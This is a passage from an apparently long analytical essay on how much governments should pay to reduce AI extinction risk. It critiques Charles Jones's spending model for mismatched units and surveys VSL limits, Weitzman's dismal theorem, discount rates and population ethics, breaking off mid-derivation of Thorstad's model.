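Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α controls how fast spending removes it. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year of GDP would eliminate. Then α = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).

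| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year of GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life, in years of average consumption | 180 ($10 million) | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
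| How fast extra consumption loses value (θ) | 2 | Fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |

In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to about 0.63%. With θ at 2, a person whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as much, which discourages very large sacrifices.

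Jones reduces the $10 million value of a life to $7.5 million because the average American is about 40 and has some 40 years left, but will have only 30 when the risk arrives ten years later. Discounting at 1% a year lowers this to about $6.8 million, or roughly 120 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year.

With these inputs, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. The lowest share among his variations is 5.9%, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

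In his 10 million simulations, which draw each input at random from the ranges in the table, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

The zeros follow from a simple rule. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when

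ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

where WTP is the person's willingness to pay to remove the removable part of the risk. In the baseline, the removable part is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 120 years of consumption is 0.6 of a year's. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If a year of GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the result would be 0.6, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. A starting risk of 0.1% would have the same effect.

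### Checking the baseline

A rough check by hand gives a different answer. In the baseline, each person would give up at least $56,000 (a year's consumption, which is less than a year's GDP) to remove 0.25 percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 if a life is worth $10 million, or about $17,000 at Jones's adjusted value of $6.8 million. Spending the first year of GDP therefore costs at least twice as much as the risk reduction is worth.

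The full 15.8% plan looks worse. Over ten years it costs each person about $88,000 in consumption and reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth between $23,000 and $33,000. For the whole country, the cost is about $900 billion per basis point, while a basis point is worth $340 billion by Jones's own simple calculation. The plan can't be the best one, because it costs nearly three times what the risk reduction is worth.

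The problem seems to be mismatched units. Jones sets income equal to 1, and a footnote explaining α treats a year of GDP as 1/*T* of that, so an income of 1 means ten years of income. But he values a life at about 120 years of consumption. Both must be in the same units for the formula to work, and in ten-year units a life is worth about 12.

With that change, the willingness to pay of 0.6 of a year's income becomes 0.06 of a period's income. The rule for spending nothing then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3, or 0.42 without Jones's rounding. Both values are below 1, so the best level of spending in the baseline is zero.

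Lashkari's version of the condition gives the same result. If every American spent one dollar, the risk in the baseline would fall by about 1 in 16 million, less than the 1 in 10 million needed to justify the dollar. Because returns diminish, each further dollar would reduce the risk by less. At $6.8 million a life, the risk reduction from the first dollar is worth about 42 cents.

This reading of Jones is probably correct. Solving his first-order condition with a period's income set to 1 and a life worth 122 gives exactly 15.8%. The same procedure reproduces, to the first decimal place, all ten other cases he reports that leave out future generations. With a life worth 12.2 and everything else unchanged, spending starts only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

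Jones may still have had some other reading in mind, but he doesn't appear to have commented on the point. His preliminary draft from January 2025 has the same mismatch, with the same footnote and the same 15.8%. His findings did not change between that draft and the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), which is in a University of Chicago Press volume. The chapter's abstract still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens the volume and gives his baseline as about 16%. When Gilson interviewed Jones in January 2026, the average was still just over 8%. Neither the chapter's public record nor the working paper's includes a correction.

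### What survives

If the mismatch is real, it undermines Jones's budget but not his price. The price of $340 billion per basis point (or about $230 billion if a life is valued at $6.8 million) is a VSL multiplied by a population, so it does not depend on the model. The budget figures of 15.8% and 8.1% depend directly on the units. With matched units and the same input ranges, some spending would be optimal in roughly 15% of the simulations, compared with the 67% Jones found.

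Jones's rough calculation with the smallest plausible inputs also gives a lower figure if the spending continues for ten years. He multiplied a 1% risk by a life worth 180 years of consumption and by 0.01, the percentage by which he guessed the risk would fall for each extra 1% of spending, and got 1.8% of GDP. With ten years of spending, a life is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption, and the answer falls to 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. That is far less than 1% of GDP but still large next to current spending.

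The corrected model also justifies heavy spending if the risk is higher. Multiplying the risk by ten exactly offsets the factor of ten in the units, so a starting risk of 10% gives 15.8% again, and a starting risk of 5% gives 8.3%. The two median risks in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites are also 5% and 10%, but the researchers were not asked about the next ten years.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending. Jones assumes that spending a year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The number is a midpoint Jones picked, and nobody has evidence for it. It implies that even the first basis point of risk reduction would cost the United States at least $550 billion. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $40 billion per basis point on cautious assumptions, and the prices philanthropic funders discuss are lower still. Jones's formula also makes the first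 dollar only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in the first year of GDP, which leaves no room for a few cheap and very effective early measures, such as basic testing of untested models.

Someone who doubts the 15.8% can therefore still accept that the United States should spend much more. Jones ends the August 2025 slides by saying that spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years this would come to $1 trillion, which would be worth the cost if it removed three or four basis points of risk. Under his own risk function, it would remove only one or two. If the first measures cost close to what Shulman and Thornley expect, it would remove many more.

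*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses a separate model that also points to a high willingness to pay. In it, a planner can guarantee that advanced AI turns out well by giving up part of the world's consumption every year. The planner would give up at least 10% even if the chance of disaster were around 1%, an estimate that Growiec and Prettner attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and place at the bottom of the range of expert views. This result doesn't depend on Jones's units. But the planner's money removes the risk completely, so the 10% is more comparable to Jones's $100,000 than to his 15.8%. The payments and benefits also continue forever, so the 10% is not a price based only on people now alive.

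### What the United States pays to avoid asteroids

Jones's price can also be compared with what a government has paid to reduce an extinction risk. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, looks at US spending on asteroid defense. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the yearly risk of a collision fatal to the country, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the spending has halved it. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 0.12 basis points.

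The implied price is $25 billion per basis point, or about $0.75 million for each American life. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier's estimate is probably a little low, because about two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would each destroy a city but are counted as if they would kill every American. Excluding them raises the price to about $42 billion per basis point, or $1.2 million a life, which is still well below Jones's figure.

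Americans do not seem to object to spending on asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% said it should be NASA's top priority and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it at all. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. The second possibility would undermine any price calculated by multiplying a VSL by a population.

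Chevalier also thinks free-riding is part of the explanation. An asteroid defence protects every country, so each has a reason to let another pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. The temptation is stronger for AI, since a country that restricts its companies to reduce the risk may lose business to one that doesn't.

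## Why prices for small risks do not scale up

Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans add up to $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times the country's GDP. Jones's price of $340 billion per basis point is one ten-thousandth of that total. Americans could not pay the full amount even to prevent certain extinction, because giving up all their consumption for the next 40 years would raise only about $760 trillion.

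The $340 billion can still be right, because a VSL is a rate for small changes in risk. It measures what a small reduction is worth to someone on a normal income, not to someone who has already spent half of that income on earlier reductions. The price per basis point therefore depends on how many basis points a government is buying and what else it is paying for.

### What a person can pay

Take a person who consumes $56,000 a year, the American average, and has a VSL of $10 million. They face a risk of death δ and can remove it by giving up a share *s* of one year's consumption. At the most they would pay, the utility they lose this year equals the risk multiplied by *V*, the utility of the rest of their life:

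*u*(*c*) − *u*((1 − *s*)*c*) = δ*V*

The straight-line method assumes that every dollar given up hurts equally. The share is then *a* = δ × $10 million / $56,000, which is 1.8% for a risk of one basis point and 179% for a risk of 1%. But the first dollars might come out of holidays and the last ones out of food. If halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, as in Jones's spending model, the equation becomes

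1/(1 − *s*) − 1 = *a*, so *s* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

This share approaches 100% as the risk grows but never reaches it. Spreading the payment over ten years makes it easier to bear, and the same formula applies with ten years of consumption instead of one.

| Risk removed | Straight-line VSL figure | Most they would pay from one year's consumption | Most they would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
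| 0.01% (one basis point) | $1,000 | $982 | $998 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $35,900 | $84,800 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | $359,000 |

For a risk of one basis point, the straight-line estimate is less than 2% too high, and correcting it lowers Jones's price only from $340 billion to $334 billion. For a 1% risk, the estimate is nearly three times too high if people pay within a year and about 18% too high if they pay over ten years. For a 10% risk, it is nearly three times too high even if they pay over ten years.

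With this utility function, the price of the next basis point is proportional to the square of consumption. Cutting consumption by 5% lowers the price by about 10%, and cutting it by 30% halves the price. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would take about 0.2% of American consumption over a decade, so their price would hardly change. If the United States spent the 15.8% that Jones recommends, his price would fall by nearly 30%.

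### The Covid-19 estimate

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) applied this reasoning to COVID-19 in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, estimating what share of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They valued a year of life at six times average annual consumption and estimated that the average victim had 14.5 years left. At a mortality rate of 0.44%, which they based on early antibody testing in Indiana, scaling in proportion to the risk gives 0.0044 × 6 × 14.5, or 38% of a year's consumption. The estimate falls to 28% after accounting for the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more. At the 0.81% mortality rate that Imperial College London had forecast, the same correction lowers the estimate from 70% to 41%.

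Jones later described the 28% as a share of GDP, but it is a share of consumption, which is about two-thirds of GDP, so the correct figure is about 18% of GDP. That is an upper limit, well above the nearly 4% that the country actually gave up.

Without the correction, estimates can exceed anything a country could pay. The economist Luigi Zingales valued the lives at stake in the pandemic at $65 trillion, when American consumption was $14.7 trillion a year. He assumed more deaths and a loss of 50 years of life per victim. The formula reduces his estimate to about $12 trillion, or 82% of a year's consumption.

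Covid-19 mostly killed old people, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.44% chance of such a catastrophe would be worth 44% of a year's consumption instead of 28%.

### When nobody knows how bad it could be

These calculations assume that the probability and the size of the loss are known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when people have to estimate them from limited evidence. His answer is the "dismal theorem".

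The argument starts with how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future, which depends on how badly they might need it then. With the utility function above, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The value of the guaranteed unit is the average of its value in each possible future, weighted by probability.

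If the future growth of consumption follows a bell curve and economists know how wide the curve is, extreme falls become improbable so quickly that the average is finite. In practice, economists have to infer the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster shrinks much more slowly as the disaster gets bigger.

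The table shows how this affects the average. It measures a disaster's size by how many times consumption is divided by ten, so a fall to a hundredth of today's consumption is twice as large as a fall to a tenth. In this illustration, a disaster twice as large is 1,000 times less likely.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Relative probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1 | 100 |
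| A hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| A ten-thousandth | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| A hundred-millionth | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million |

The last column falls at first and then grows without limit, so the average is infinite, and people would give up almost everything they have for a little insurance against the worst case. More observations make the tail thinner and delay the point at which the column starts to grow, but no finite number of them prevents the growth.

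Everyone would be dead long before consumption fell to a hundred-millionth. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends, and ties it to the value people place on civilisation's survival. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is worth 100 years of consumption per person, roughly the VSL of an individual, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 years. The floor makes the average finite, but the theorem shows that the average still grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises, however much evidence people have.

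An analyst who prices this kind of catastrophe therefore has to choose a value for civilisation's survival, and Weitzman thinks nobody can hope to know it to better than a factor of ten. In his example, a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5% chance of happening and survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption, so people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid the risk. This follows from the budget formula, since 0.5% of 1,000 is 5, and 5/(1 + 5) is 83%. If survival were valued using a $10 million VSL instead, the answer would be 47%.

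The choice also affects the price of one basis point. If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, one basis point is worth about $1.7 trillion to the United States, five times the figure based on an ordinary VSL. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, supports using a higher value than the VSL because extinction would also prevent all future lives, which the sum of the VSLs of people alive at the time leaves out.

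The economist William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied to Weitzman the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009). He accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The distribution must have a tail fat enough that extreme disasters are not negligible, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the average is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can proceed.

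Nordhaus is right that the infinity depends on these assumptions, as Weitzman had anticipated. Weitzman argues that analysts can always remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or capping the value of an extra unit, but the result is still a very large number that depends on where they set the limit. For anyone setting a price, this dependence on an arbitrary limit is a bigger problem than the infinity. In a later restatement, Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical form he gave them.

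Once someone chooses a finite value for avoiding extinction, a one-basis-point cut in its probability is worth a small fraction of that value, so the price need not be infinite. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen nightmare scenarios comparable to climate change, though his intuition is that climate change is the most worrying. He worries less about asteroids because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. AI has no such record, so by his reasoning it belongs with climate change among the more worrying risks.

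### Several catastrophes at once

A government that prices AI risk also faces pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the government cannot price each of these separately and add up the results.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen on the same future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. People care equally about consumption today and on that date, and they give up the same share of it at both times. With the utility function used above, they would give up 33% to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat. They would give up 40% when the other also threatens them, because it would leave them poorer and make the consumption they save more valuable. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because after giving up 40% they have less left to spend.

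Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Preventing either one alone is worthwhile, because the benefit is 40%. But once people have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only a third of their remaining consumption (a further 20 points out of 60), which is less than the 35% it costs. The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

Tackling the worst threat first can also be a mistake. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, people would give up 50% of consumption to prevent one large catastrophe and 37.5% to prevent each of two smaller ones. Preventing the large one costs 33% of consumption, and preventing each smaller one costs 20%. If the government could prevent only one, it should choose the large one, but if it can prevent any combination, it should prevent only the two smaller ones.

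Many small measures can cause the same problem. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, the government should stop after 17 of them, even though each further measure would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real threats: a severe pandemic, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. People would pay between about 1% and 16% of consumption to avert each one. Those amounts add up to 46%, but averting all seven is worth only 34%. Averting each threat passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet the government should avert only five and leave out earthquakes and climate change. If people dislike large losses more strongly, it should avert climate change but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers speculative, and AI is not among the seven threats.

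### A price for AI alone

Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, a government that averts one catastrophe should require a higher ratio of benefit to cost before averting the next, and the required ratio rises with the value of averting the first. By their rough numbers, a government that had already averted the five threats should buy a small measure to reduce AI risk only if it were worth about 1.45 times its cost. A ministry that would pay up to $5 billion per basis point of AI risk reduction before dealing with those threats should pay no more than about $3.4 billion afterwards.

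Other threats that the government leaves in place have the opposite effect, because they raise the value of whatever AI safety saves. Which effect is larger depends on the government's whole programme, so a ministry should publish its price for reducing AI risk together with its assumptions about other large risks.

These interactions don't matter much at the scale of current proposals. The ordinary rule works well when the measures are few and small compared with the economy, as they are in Shulman and Thornley's entire programme, including its pandemic measures. The interactions become important at budgets of several percent of GDP a year, which is the optimal range in Jones's model. At that scale, an office that approves AI measures one at a time against a fixed price would approve too many.

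### Lost lives as well as lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck's first paper treats every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. It converts deaths into lost consumption by assuming a VSL of six times a person's lifetime consumption. A 1% chance of death is then at least as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so a pandemic that killed 4% of the population would be as bad as a permanent 20% cut in everyone's consumption.

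*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) models deaths directly, separating catastrophes that lower everybody's consumption from those that kill a share of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. The 1918 influenza pandemic was close to the second kind, killing 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely affecting GDP. Using mid-range values for a life and cautious estimates of how often such pandemics occur, Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up more than 10% of consumption, every year from now on, to avoid them. Part of that figure comes from the separate risk of economic disasters, which raises the amount people would give up to avoid pandemics.

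They defend using the value of a statistical life (VSL) because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. A 1% chance of extinction does too, but their model assumes that some people always survive and go on earning, consuming and having children. Its estimates are therefore more convincing for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than for one that kills everyone.

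### Accepting a risk instead of removing one

An AI company that releases a more dangerous model adds to the risk people face. Economists call the compensation those people would want in return their willingness to accept. Unlike what people would pay to remove a risk, this amount is not limited by their income.

Weitzman includes the equation for it. If *q* is the added chance of death and *A* is the extra consumption that exactly makes up for it,

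(1 − *q*) × *U*(*c* + *A*) = *U*(*c*)

Here *U* is the utility of being alive at a given level of consumption, and death has a utility of zero. The table shows the solution for the same person as before, who receives the compensation within one year.

| Added risk of death | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $982 | $1,018 |
| 0.1% | $8,500 | $12,200 |
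| 0.5% | $26,400 | $490,000 |
| 1% | $35,900 | No sum is enough |

The two amounts are almost equal at one basis point but diverge quickly as the risk grows, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Above a risk of about 0.56%, no payment is large enough, because with this utility function even unlimited money for a year adds only about 1/180 of the utility of the life at stake. If civilisation's survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, the cut-off drops to about 0.1%, or ten basis points.

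The cut-off depends on the assumptions. If the extra consumption lasted for the rest of a 40-year life, the person would accept a risk of up to about 18% for a large enough sum. If utility rose without limit, any risk short of certain death would have a finite price. Martin and Pindyck assume that people who die keep some utility, partly because they can leave money to their families, but after extinction nobody would be left to inherit.

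The budget constraint explains almost none of the fourfold gap in Sunstein's example of a 1-in-100,000 risk, because the equation gives a difference of less than 1% at that level. The rest must have another cause, such as people's resentment at having a new risk imposed on them. The price of such a risk does not settle whether anyone may impose it without consent.

The equation gives a price of about $346 billion for the United States, close to Jones's, for one model release that adds a single basis point of risk. But the price rises as releases accumulate. After thirty basis points, people who had been fully compensated for the earlier risk would want about $4,900 each for the next basis point, or $1.7 trillion nationally. After fifty, they would want about $116,000 each. A regulator that charged companies for the risk they add would therefore have to keep raising the price, which would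 become a risk limit once no payment was enough.

AI companies do not pay the public this kind of compensation in cash, but their products might provide some. Money compensates people poorly here because its value to a person falls as they get richer, which is less true of longer life. In earlier work, Jones asked what extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year, and found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates.

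## Future generations and the discount rate

Most of the prices so far count only people who are alive now or soon will be, and several discount deaths that would occur years from now. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. How much this adds to the price of a one-basis-point reduction in risk depends partly on how heavily future losses are discounted, and partly on whether preventing people from ever existing counts as a loss.

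### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build a government's discount rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the British Treasury commissioned, give the version that the Treasury uses:

*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*

The discount rate is *r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*. Pure time preference, δ, is the percentage by which wellbeing counts for less each year merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and μ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if μ is 2, as in Jones's spending model, it is worth a quarter as much. *L* is an allowance for catastrophic and other large risks. The British values are 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ, 2% for *g* and 1% for *L*, so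 *r* is 3.5%.

More than half of Britain's standard discount rate comes from expected economic growth, which is a poor reason to discount lives. People in 2060 will probably be richer than people today, so an extra pound will do less for them, but being alive won't matter less to them. British guidance therefore leaves out the growth term for health and discounts it at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom prefer to discount health at the standard rate and raise its monetary value every year, perhaps by about 2%, which gives nearly the same answer.

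### The rates governments use

US agencies use discount rates of 3% and 7%, which come from White House guidance issued in 2003. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget replaced both with a single rate of 2%. It calculated this rate by averaging the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds over 30 years (1.7%) and adding 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation. The rate was to fall for distant effects, reaching 1.1% for those in 2164 to 2172, according to the National Law Review. The Trump administration withdrew the 2023 guidance early in 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance.

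HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance sets a discount rate of 3.5% for short-term proposals in Britain. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ, the Treasury said before the Budget of 28 October 2026 that it would cut this to 3%. Freeman and Groom had recommended that rate in June. They also proposed a special rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe disasters, because such projects pay off when people are poorest and need the money most. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to fit this description too, though each project would need the Treasury's consent.

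| Yearly rate | Source | Weight of a loss in 10 years | Weight of a loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US guidance, higher rate | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 3.5% | UK guidance of February 2026 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 3% | US guidance, lower rate; announced UK rate | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 0.86 | 0.23 |

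The last column is calculated with each rate constant for a century, but British rates fall after 30 years. Under Freeman and Groom's full schedule, a loss in 100 years has a weight of 0.08 for ordinary projects and 0.34 for protection against disasters.

The discount rate matters much less for a catastrophe ten years off than for one a century off. Shulman and Thornley's cautious price is about $127 billion per basis point of risk reduction before discounting. For a catastrophe ten years off, that falls to $104 billion at a 2% rate and $65 billion at 7%. For the same catastrophe a century off, it falls to $17.5 billion at 2% and $146 million at 7%, which is 120 times less. Livermore warns that ordinary discounting can make even extreme harms look unimportant.

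Most forecasts of AI catastrophe concern the next few decades, so the discount rate has only a modest effect on the value assigned to the victims' lives, but it has a very large effect on the value assigned to later generations. If humanity ended in 2035, for example, the lives of people who would have been born in the 2130s would be discounted over about a century.

### Whether later should count for less

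The growth term is based on a forecast that people will be richer. Philosophers and economists have argued for a century over pure time preference, which has no such forecast to support it. Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones.

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that when a harm happens matters no more morally than where it happens, so a death in a thousand years is as bad as one today. They considered the usual reasons for discounting, such as that future people will be richer, that predictions are uncertain and that invested money grows. Each can justify an adjustment in particular cases, but none shows that time itself matters. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts as much as a billion deaths 425 years from now.

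Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, largely agreed. He accepted one reason for pure time preference, the chance that humanity will die out and future people will never exist, and set δ at 0.1% a year to reflect it. With μ at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%.

Nordhaus objected that a discount rate should match the choices people make between present and future. He used 1.5% for δ and 2 for μ, which with 2% growth gives 5.5%, about the return he assumed capital earns. A government that invests in projects returning 1.4% when others would return 5.5% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. He also considered a hypothetical flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards. With Stern's values, including a δ of 0.1%, people today should give up about 56% of one year's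 consumption to remove it.

Nordhaus is persuasive about how to choose between investments. But market returns reflect what living people choose for themselves and their heirs, and people in the 2130s take no part in today's markets. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the British review that any rate above zero is "difficult to justify morally". Freeman and Groom kept 0.5%, citing the available evidence and expert opinion, though they concede that there are few good estimates of what society prefers.

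If the chance of extinction is the only good reason for pure time preference, the discount rate includes the risk that the ministry is paying to reduce. Jones's baseline, a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over a decade, is about 0.1% a year, so AI alone would account for all of Stern's δ. A measure that makes extinction less likely should also lower the discount rate on all later costs and benefits. An analyst who takes the rate from an official table will miss this benefit.

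The *L* of 1% in current British guidance combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete. The guidance doesn't say how much each contributes, so an analyst can't infer a chance of extinction from it. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving another century. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but treat it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

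One estimate of the discount rate includes a 0.5-point reduction for rare disasters. The risk of a disaster lowers the rate if there would be survivors, because they would be poor and anything saved for them would be worth more. Extinction risk raises it, because nobody would be left to benefit. The risk of an AI catastrophe could therefore push the rate either way, depending on whether anyone would survive.

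### Why extinction might be worse than the deaths it causes

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war kills only about 80 million more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it also prevents all future lives. Shulman and Thornley summarise the best-known argument for this view: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives would be good on average, and other things equal it is better if the future contains more good lives, so losing all of them would be an overwhelming moral loss.

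Even a modest chance of long survival supports the premise that the expected number of future people is very large. If humanity kept its present size and lasted a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, about 100 trillion more people would live. A 1% chance of that adds a trillion people to the expected number, more than a hundred times the number alive today.

Some people who care a great deal about the long-term future doubt that later lives would be good, and think preventing future suffering is more urgent than ensuring that future people exist. For example, a stable dictatorship with advanced AI could make humanity's survival much less valuable.

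Philosophers disagree about the premise that more good lives are better. The question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so adding a happy person is good in the same way as making an existing person happier. This view implies the premise, and it makes extinction worse than the deaths it causes by the value of the future lives it prevents. It also implies that some vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers take it as a reason to reject the total view.

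Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad only for those who die in it. On such a view, the price of cutting extinction risk by one basis point stays close to the total value of the present lives it would be expected to save, such as Jones's $340 billion.

These views face two other problems. First, most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would certainly live in agony, so an unborn person's prospects seem to count when they are bad, and it is hard to explain why they shouldn't count when they are good. The second problem is consistency. There are three possible worlds to compare: one without a certain child, one in which the child has a decent life, and one in which the same child has an excellent life. If adding a child makes a world neither better nor worse, both worlds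 with the child are as good as the world without. But the excellent life is clearly better for the child than the decent one, so the two worlds with the child can't be equally good. Defenders can reply that some of these worlds can't be ranked against each other. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't give a ministry a number to use in setting a threshold.

### What later generations add to the price

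A government can estimate how much this dispute matters by comparing the remaining life-years of people now alive with all future life-years. In the table, the population would stay at its present size forever without a catastrophe, and a year of life has the same value whenever it is lived. People now alive have an average of 43 years left, roughly the American figure, and their numbers fall steadily to zero over 86 years.

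| Yearly discount rate | People now alive, average years left after discounting | Everyone, now and later, in the same units | Increase from counting later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12 | 15 | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 22 | 34 | 1.6 times |
| 2% | 26 | 50 | 1.9 times |
| 0.1% | 42 | 1,000 | 24 times |

At ordinary government discount rates, counting every future generation raises the willingness-to-pay threshold by between a fifth and nine-tenths, compared with counting only people alive today. A ministry that applies such a rate to lives gives almost no weight to people born more than a century from now, whatever it thinks of population ethics. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, counting future generations makes the threshold 24 times as high. If the value of a year of life rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, it roughly triples the threshold.

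Jones also tries a threefold increase, but derives it differently. He adds one future generation the same size as the present population and values each of its lives at twice a present one, because its members would have their whole lives ahead of them, while the average American is about 40. This triples the value of survival, and on his simple calculation would raise the price from $340 billion to about $1 trillion per basis point.

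In his spending model, the best budget rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. Across the simulations, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs where the best budget is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

Both of Jones's budgets appear to have the same mismatch of units as the rest of his results. With the units matched, the baseline budget is zero, and adding the future generation raises it to about 5% of GDP. The extra generation therefore matters more in the corrected model, because without it no spending is worthwhile. Jones stops at one generation to keep his case conservative, and he does not argue that one is the right number. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximise the sum of wellbeing, would object that this leaves out almost all future people.

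### Thorstad's model

A long future has value only if humanity survives to have it. The philosopher David Thorstad works out what follows in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life is worth *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* that humanity goes extinct. The expected value of the future is then

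*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

A constant extinction risk reduces the value of future centuries exactly as a discount rate does. The whole future is worth only four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% a century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

Now suppose that a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth this century's *v* plus the value of everything after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

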